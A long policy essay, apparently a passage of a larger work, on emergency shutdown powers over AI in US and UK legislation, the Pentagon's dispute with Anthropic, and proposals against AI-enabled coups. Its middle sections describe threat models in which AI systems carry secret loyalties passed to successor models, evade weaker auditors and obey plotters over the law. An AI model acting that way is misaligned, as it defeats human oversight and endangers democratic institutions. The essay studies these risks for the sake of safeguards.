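An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require the company to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down completely. Lieu's office describes a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down, but the bill itself only requires the Secretary to consider making companies able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities or move people to an earlier version. The Secretary could presumably still order these milder steps, because the bill introduces its list of possible actions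 with "may include".

Those words also permit orders that nobody in Congress foresaw. The Supreme Court struck down Donald Trump's emergency tariffs because the 1977 law listed what presidents could do and taxing was not on the list. Judges reviewing an unexpected order under H.R. 9917 would have little more than the word "proportionate" to rely on.

The power over individual accounts is the most carelessly drafted part of the bill. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's own terms of service, and the Secretary could order them to do so after an incident. Those terms often forbid legal activity. OpenAI's rules, for example, have barred people from using its tools for political campaigning. A Secretary could therefore try to suspend the accounts of a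 party's volunteers because they might use the tools for lawful campaigning. The requirement of proportionality ought to prevent this, but the bill gives users no appeal of their own.

### Appeals, fines and secrecy

A company must carry out an order as soon as practicable, tell users about it where it can, and preserve the model and its records. Preserving the model keeps a shutdown reversible and lets investigators find out what went wrong.

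The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is denied, so officials can reject it without giving a reason or even reading it. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, but it doesn't remove judges' usual power to suspend an agency's order during review, so the company's protection depends mainly on a judge acting quickly.

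A company that breaks the bill's ordinary rules faces a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order faces up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must offer a hearing before imposing either fine. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue in 25 days. The largest AI companies could afford to hold out for longer, but the Attorney General could ask a court to make them comply.

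Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws do not cover the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help somebody else do the same. But voters who learned of an order might never see the evidence behind it. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

The worst omission is an end date for orders. An order would last until the Secretary lifted it, and the Secretary would never have to show that the danger continued. The power itself has no sunset clause either.

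### The British proposals

Britain's proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drew up a shutdown clause with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

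*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), Sobel's clause, would allow a minister to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Under the clause, a risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe and widespread loss of life.

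Sobel's test is much stricter than the American one, and a biased chatbot would fall far short of it. But the power is blunter, because the main clause provides only for a shutdown and does not require the minister to consider a milder measure first. The data centre being shut down may also hold hospital records and newspaper websites.

Within seven days the minister would have to report to Parliament, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could vary or cancel the government's action and order compensation, which the American bill does not provide for. However, the clause lets operators seek these remedies only when officials act, for example by closing premises, against someone they suspect of breaking the rules. An operator who objected to the shutdown order itself would have to seek ordinary judicial review.

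MPs debated Sobel's clause in June, but it did not become part of the bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he called them a "vital safety net" that could stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Sobel's clause would not allow this, because a network must be compromised before anyone can act. A minister who acted earlier might prevent more damage, but would rely on a forecast and make more mistakes.

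In August the British government proposed powers of its own to ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Under clauses in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could order, for example, an energy company to remove a supplier's software. The minister would have to consider the order proportionate and necessary to deal with a risk to national security. Ministers would normally publish a notice of each order but could leave out sensitive parts, and they could forbid the company to reveal that the order existed.

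Ministers could not use these supplier bans to take a chatbot away from the public, because the orders would go to organisations that provide essential services. In August Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, tabled an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots. If it does, ministers could probably use the bill's separate clause on national-security directions against a chatbot's provider. In early September Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

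On 19 October the British government tabled a clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objects that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect and test models made anywhere in the world. A foreign developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model.

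The government's clause seems milder than Sobel's, since Smith does not describe a power to switch models off. Smith's complaint about timing is still fair, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments and Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. The detailed rules will come later in regulations, which MPs can normally approve or reject but not amend. None of the British proposals had become law when the bill reached that stage in late October.

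### How the proposals measure up

The table compares the proposals with the safeguards that earlier emergency powers had or lacked.

| Rule | H.R. 9917 | Sobel's clause | British supplier bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else confirms the emergency | No | No | No |
| The law lists the permitted actions | Yes, but the list is open-ended | Yes, mainly shutdown | Yes, but the list is open-ended |
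| Orders end on a set date | No | No | No |
| Legislators have a say | Report with no deadline | Report within seven days, and a debate if possible | Vote on which organisations ministers may direct, then an annual report |
| Prompt hearing | Petition to the Secretary, and a court with no deadline | High Court for enforcement action, otherwise judicial review | Consultation beforehand unless security prevents it, then judicial review |
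| Elections protected | No | No | No |

None of the proposals would require a legislature to vote to keep an order in force, let alone by the rising majorities that Ackerman recommends. The British supplier clauses come closest to a sunset clause. In an urgent case, ministers could make regulations specifying which organisations to regulate without first getting Parliament's approval, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Orders already given would remain valid after the regulations lapsed, and ministers could make the same regulations again.

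The sponsors could answer that these rules are too heavy for software, because nobody goes to prison when a company switches off a server and companies that earn $500 million a year have good lawyers. That argument is reasonable for an agent that manages warehouses, but weaker for a product that tens of millions of people use during an election.

### An order a week before an election

Suppose 40 million American voters use a particular chatbot. A week before the 2028 presidential election, the Secretary of Homeland Security announces that the chatbot has been steering users towards the opposition's candidate. The developer did not intend this, so the Secretary calls it a loss of control and orders the company to shut the chatbot down.

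The Secretary might be right that it matters. The hidden chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion by roughly one percentage point, if at all. If the chatbot in this case changed the vote of one user in 100, it would change 400,000 votes nationally. About 3 per cent of American votes come from Georgia, so about 12,000 of the changed votes would be there. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. The estimate is probably too high, because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income, but a responsible official could not ignore the possibility.

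The company has until Thursday 2 November to petition the Secretary. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until Tuesday 7 November, election day, and can reject the petition by not responding. Congress usually breaks before an election, and the Secretary's report to it has no deadline anyway. If the company defied the order for the whole week, its fines could reach $140 million.

The company's best chance is to go straight to the appeals court and ask the judges to suspend the order. Courts can move quickly. In January 2025 the Supreme Court took only a week after hearing arguments to uphold a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The ruling was unanimous and rested largely on the government's national-security concerns. But Congress had debated and passed that law, whereas in the chatbot case the judges would be reviewing one official's opinion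 about a machine's goals, based partly on evidence the public could not see.

A Secretary who had made up the whole story would also have that week. The director of the cybersecurity agency might refuse to cooperate, but the president could fire the director. Trump fired Chris Krebs from that job in November 2020 after Krebs publicly vouched for the security of the election Trump had just lost.

The order would exclude people only slightly, because everyone could still vote and get information elsewhere. Voters who relied on the chatbot to translate a ballot or find a polling station would suffer most. The risk of error is higher, because an official with a few days could not establish why a chatbot's answers were uneven, just as Brazil's electoral judges could not.

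Backlash could do more harm than either. If the opposition's candidate then lost Georgia by 10,000 votes, many of that candidate's supporters would blame the shutdown. Their complaint would be reasonable even if the Secretary had been right about the bias, because nobody could show how the state would have voted without the shutdown. The order could therefore discredit an honest result, which a small chatbot bias would be much less likely to do.

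A full shutdown would also fail the necessity step of the proportionality test, because a narrower order could deal with the bias and leave the rest of the service running. The order could require the company to return to the version it used before the problem appeared, or to stop the chatbot from discussing the candidates and refer users to their local election office. It could also require the company to tell users what had happened. A mistaken order of this kind would do voters very little harm.

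But banning all shutdowns before an election would go too far. If an AI system broke into the voter roll database and began deleting names, the Secretary should shut the AI system down at once and explain why the same day, because every hour of delay could deprive people of their votes.

A better rule would let the Secretary act immediately but require a judge's approval soon afterwards. American law already treats urgent national-security wiretaps this way. The Attorney General can authorise one immediately but must apply within seven days to a special court, whose judges routinely review secret evidence. H.R. 9917 could make every shutdown order expire after seven days unless a court approves it, or after 24 hours in the two months before a federal election. Congress should also delete the reference to terms of service and require actual or imminent harm for every kind of incident.

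Britain would have a different problem in the last week of a general election campaign, because Parliament dissolves 25 working days before the vote. A minister who used Sobel's clause then would have no sitting Parliament to report to, and the debate would have to wait until after the election. The 28-day limit on urgent regulations in the government's supplier clauses also does not run while Parliament is dissolved. By convention, ministers postpone decisions that can wait until after the election and consult the opposition about those that cannot. The bill could turn that convention into law by requiring the opposition leader's consent to any shutdown order during a campaign, or a judge's approval if there were no time to ask.

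Even a well-drafted British law would not cover orders from the American government. Most of the chatbots that British voters use belong to American companies, and an order under H.R. 9917 to shut one down could cut off British users in the week of a British election. They could not appeal against the order or vote against the government that gave it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that in June MPs rejected, by 255 votes to 77, an amendment that would have required a strategy for reducing Britain's reliance on foreign technology.

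## Government power over AI developers

The American and British shutdown powers are still proposals, but in 2026 the American government used powers it already had against an AI developer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A democracy that wants to stop people from using AI to seize power needs some authority over the few companies that build the strongest systems. But officials can use that authority for other purposes, and it puts them closer to the technology a coup would need.

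### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted it for all lawful purposes. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) recounts that Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security in February 2026. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

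According to S&P Global, the Pentagon held that a private company could not dictate how the military uses its tools in a national-security emergency. This is partly an argument about democracy, because Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance and voters can replace the president who applies them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Another supplier might also impose limits for worse reasons than Anthropic's. In 2022 Elon Musk, who had no electoral mandate, declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

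Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that "lawful" was too loose a limit on surveillance. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these into a profile of almost anyone. Legislators did not anticipate this when they wrote the privacy laws. The company also argued that a supplier may decide what it sells, and that the government may not punish it for publicly criticising government policy.

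The Pentagon is right that elected legislators, not a supplier, should set the limits on military AI. But Congress had not set them, and a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another. The Pentagon did so within hours of Hegseth's announcement, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. The designation went much further than changing suppliers, because it stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Hegseth had at first announced that they could do no business with Anthropic at all.

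### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let officials keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. One, in the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the other, a 2018 procurement law, covers a similar risk from "any person". Both require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, which is the necessity step of the proportionality test. Anthropic had to challenge its designations under the two laws in separate courts.

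Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation under the military code on 26 March and halted Trump's order to the other agencies. According to The Public's Radio, she noted that the government usually reserves the label for foreign intelligence agencies and similar threats. DW reports that she accepted that the government could stop using Anthropic's products, but thought it was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as seeing no legal support for the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

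Lin reached the same conclusion in her final ruling in August, calling the designation unlawful retaliation and finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

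A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

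The wording of the two laws probably explains much of the difference. One refers to an adversary, which hardly describes an American company that argues openly with the Pentagon, while the other refers to a person, which certainly includes such a company. Katsas's concern is reasonable, since a commander needs to know that software will not change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But if a supplier becomes a security risk because it might build limits into its product, the government can apply that label to any AI company that trains its models to refuse something officials want. An open limit in a contract is much less dangerous than a hidden one, and the government can decline to sign a contract that contains one.

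The final ruling came five months after the March suspension, and Anthropic could afford to wait. It went public in November in a record-breaking share sale. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February. No judge would then have ruled on whether the threat was lawful, and misuse of this kind would have been harder to detect.

### Officials who can refuse

The limits Anthropic asked for also matter for a larger danger, that a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. The plotters could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. They could make AI systems secretly loyal to them and let others install those systems in the government and the army. Or they could keep the most powerful AI for themselves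 and use it to plan, hack or build weapons better than anyone else can.

Replacing people with AI matters because rulers depend on people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building, the soldiers moved slowly, and within hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. In Brazil the heads of the army and air force refused to join a plot to keep Jair Bolsonaro in office after his defeat in 2022. In both countries the law forbade what the president wanted, but stopping him still depended on people refusing to cooperate.

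Replacing officers with AI systems could make unlawful orders much more likely to be carried out. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, any one of whom could stop it, and each is 90 per cent likely to obey. The order gets through about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of those officers, it gets through 59 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). Real officers do not decide independently, as this calculation assumes. They watch one another, and each is more willing to refuse if others are likely to, so removing most of them would also make the remaining five more likely to obey.

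This could happen without any general intending it. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The same could happen in civilian offices, where a president could put loyal AI systems into an electoral commission or use cheap AI labour to enforce every minor regulation against opponents. Governments seldom enforce regulations this way now, partly because they lack the staff.

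Secret loyalties would more likely come from a company. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, until one was running military equipment. Outside inspectors might miss the loyalty if their own AI were weaker than the company's. So far, researchers have only shown that they can train models to hide simple aims. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might instead hack the army's robots or quietly build its own drones. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened, so the group would not need to defeat the whole army.

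These are arguments and scenarios, and Forethought's researchers attach no probability to them. The historical part is the most secure, because soldiers' unwillingness to take part is a large reason established democracies rarely suffer coups. The claims about AI depended on systems far more capable than those of April 2025. One precondition has since moved closer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

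### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system or get around a company's security. It also recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the army buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different developers. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would still have to put down any insurrection.

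Other measures would help enforce those rules. Independent auditors would search models and their training data for hidden loyalties, and companies would secure their systems against their own chief executives. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered it. Congress, auditors and many employees should know what the strongest models can do, including those a company uses only internally.

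Forethought put particular hope in contracts between companies and governments, reasoning that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But when Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to such terms, the Pentagon replaced the company and called it a risk. A contract alone is therefore not enough. Katsas's worry that a company might quietly change how military software behaves is also close to Forethought's own worry about secret loyalties. Letting each company decide what its military models refuse is therefore not a satisfactory answer either.

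Congress could meet both concerns with a law that specifies which orders a military AI system must refuse, such as orders to act against a sitting legislature, and requires every supplier to build in those refusals and no undisclosed ones. Commanders would know in advance what the software would not do, and a president could not remove the rule by changing suppliers. The law would still leave hard cases. In a constitutional crisis, when officials disagree about which order is lawful, an AI system would be no better able than a human officer to determine who is right, which is a good reason to keep human officers in the chain of command.

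### The case for strong powers

Other writers worry more about what many people could do with AI than about what a few could. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven.

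Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how they govern themselves. At present states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can make all states cooperate, and some people would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could devastate civilisation. In a world of eight billion that is 800 people, and a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would miss eight.

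That arithmetic is why Bostrom discusses near-total surveillance, in which every person would wear a device that records what they do. He does not propose building it now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it. By the standards of militant democracy it would be a terrible defence, because it would remove the privacy that any opposition needs to organise.

Bostrom's hypothesis supports control over AI developers better than it supports surveillance of everybody. If a future model could help an ordinary person make a pandemic virus, a government could supervise the few companies able to train it far more cheaply and less intrusively than it could watch every possible user. But that control would give a few officials great influence over the systems that could help a small group seize power. To limit both dangers, Forethought's researchers propose sharing the most dangerous capabilities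 with several vetted groups, rather than with the public or a single office. Bostrom's argument also applies only where attackers have the advantage over defenders. If defenders can use the same model to find and fix a weakness first, wide access may be safer.

### A ban and a speed limit

The harshest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Labs would have to give the secretary complete access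 to their computers and buildings. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could face ten-year bans from the industry.

An effective ban on superintelligence would prevent exclusive access more completely than any other proposal, because nobody would have the technology. The ban would have to cover the government's own projects, or the government, which controls the army, would be the only group able to build superintelligence. The permits are more worrying, because the president could appoint and dismiss the secretary, who could see inside every leading lab and decide which ones could continue. If the government had held this power in February 2026, it could have threatened Anthropic with the loss of its permit as well as its military business.

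In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes any general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first. He instead proposes legislation to slow development. Labs would have to assess the risks of every frontier model, including those used only internally, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Labs would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

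The government could block a release and even a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model without any imminent danger if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The House shutdown bill at least requires an incident first. Amodei, whose company had spent the year in court, wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further, which would keep one captured or hostile agency from having complete control.

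Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of this, with a 14-day waiting period, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The gap between 14 days and 60 is the best evidence for Amodei's argument that companies under commercial pressure need a law. According to Parekh, on the day Amodei published, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

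### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates, often by writing rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

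The charge of regulatory capture is partly right. An established company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and the people qualified to staff the agency would mostly come from the labs. But the charge does not fit the waiting period well, because the wait sets back the leading company most. Anthropic's rivals could spend those 60 to 90 days catching up. A legislator who feared capture could keep the waiting period and pay for the testing with public money.

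Liability has the advantage of giving power to judges and juries, whom no president could dismiss over a verdict, and of letting companies start work without permission. It suits harms that leave someone able to sue, but it does nothing about a coup, since the new rulers would control the courts. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, which seems better than choosing between them.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, also distrusts Amodei's plan, but for the opposite reason. He thinks it leaves too much to the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. His newsletter article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that bank inspectors are effective only because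 the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by giving an agency the power to stop a training run. Sacks and Karpf would probably agree that a company's chief executive should not choose the people who supervise it.

### Resilience instead of control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose government control over who can build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies is hard to enforce because others soon learn to build them more cheaply. They also argue that it makes everyone depend on those companies, so one failure or one corrupt executive can do enormous harm.

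One recommended approach is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm, whatever its source. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Software companies can use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its delay, which is encouraging but also shows how many there were. In politics, resilience would include paper ballots, several independent news organisations and courts that can act quickly.

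Resilience does well on all four tests. It excludes nobody, a mistaken precaution does little harm, it gives no movement a grievance, and a hostile government gains few new powers from it. But it relies on society having time to respond. If AI speeds up its own development as METR's figure suggests, society may not have the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although they could fairly reply that faster research in a lab need not mean faster change in an army or a ministry. A democracy also may not recover from a successful coup.

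Control and resilience overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. Most of Forethought's safeguards against coups, such as using several suppliers, dividing command and keeping human officials in sensitive posts, are forms of resilience. A government has to adopt them, but it can do so without an agency that decides who may train a model.

### A national race

Some Americans want the government to go further than licensing and build superintelligence itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters argue that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, so a democracy should be first. They also say a single project would be easier to protect from spies than several competing companies, and would not have to cut corners to beat a domestic rival.

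*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if superintelligence would let a country overpower its rivals, as the supporters assume, it would also let the people who control it overpower their own courts and legislature. A race makes this more likely because it justifies secrecy and haste. Forethought's researchers reach a similar conclusion. When several labs are at a similar level, each can test the others' systems for hidden loyalties, whereas a single project with a long lead would have to audit itself, and the government and army would depend on one supplier.

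Katzke and Futerman show that merging the labs is a poor way to compete and that an agreement to slow down together would be very valuable, but not that a democracy could safely let a dictatorship win. Amodei takes a middle position. He wants to deny China advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety, and he welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

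### Who would hold the power

The table compares the proposals by who would control them and what they would do to access.

| Proposal | Who holds the power | Who can remove them | Effect on access to the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | The defence secretary | The president | Reduces the number of suppliers the army can use |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A secretary for AI | The president | Denies superintelligence to everyone, but gives one department access to every lab |
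| Amodei's legislation | An agency that can stop training | Depends on how Congress sets it up | Slows all labs and leaves the strongest models with them |
| Liability, as Sacks prefers | Judges and juries | Only Congress can remove a federal judge | Leaves it with the companies |
| Resilience | Many separate bodies | Voters, courts and boards, depending on the body | Spreads it |
| A single national project | The project's head and the president | The president | Narrows it to a few people |

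A president could remove most of the people who would hold these powers. Congress has tried to prevent this at other agencies by letting a president dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has let Trump remove leaders of several such agencies while their lawsuits over the removals continued, although it has suggested that the Federal Reserve is different. Legislators who want an AI agency to resist a president therefore cannot rely on job protections for its leaders.

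Democracies can require the agency to get someone else's consent for its decisions. A judge would have to approve any order that stops a company from training or selling a model, based on evidence the company can see and answer. State governments could keep enforcing their own rules, as Amodei proposes. Forethought also recommends that representatives of every major party have access to the most capable models for planning and strategy, even when the public does not. Opposition legislators with that access could check whether a model is as dangerous as the government alleges, and would notice if the government had begun using a better model than it had shown them.
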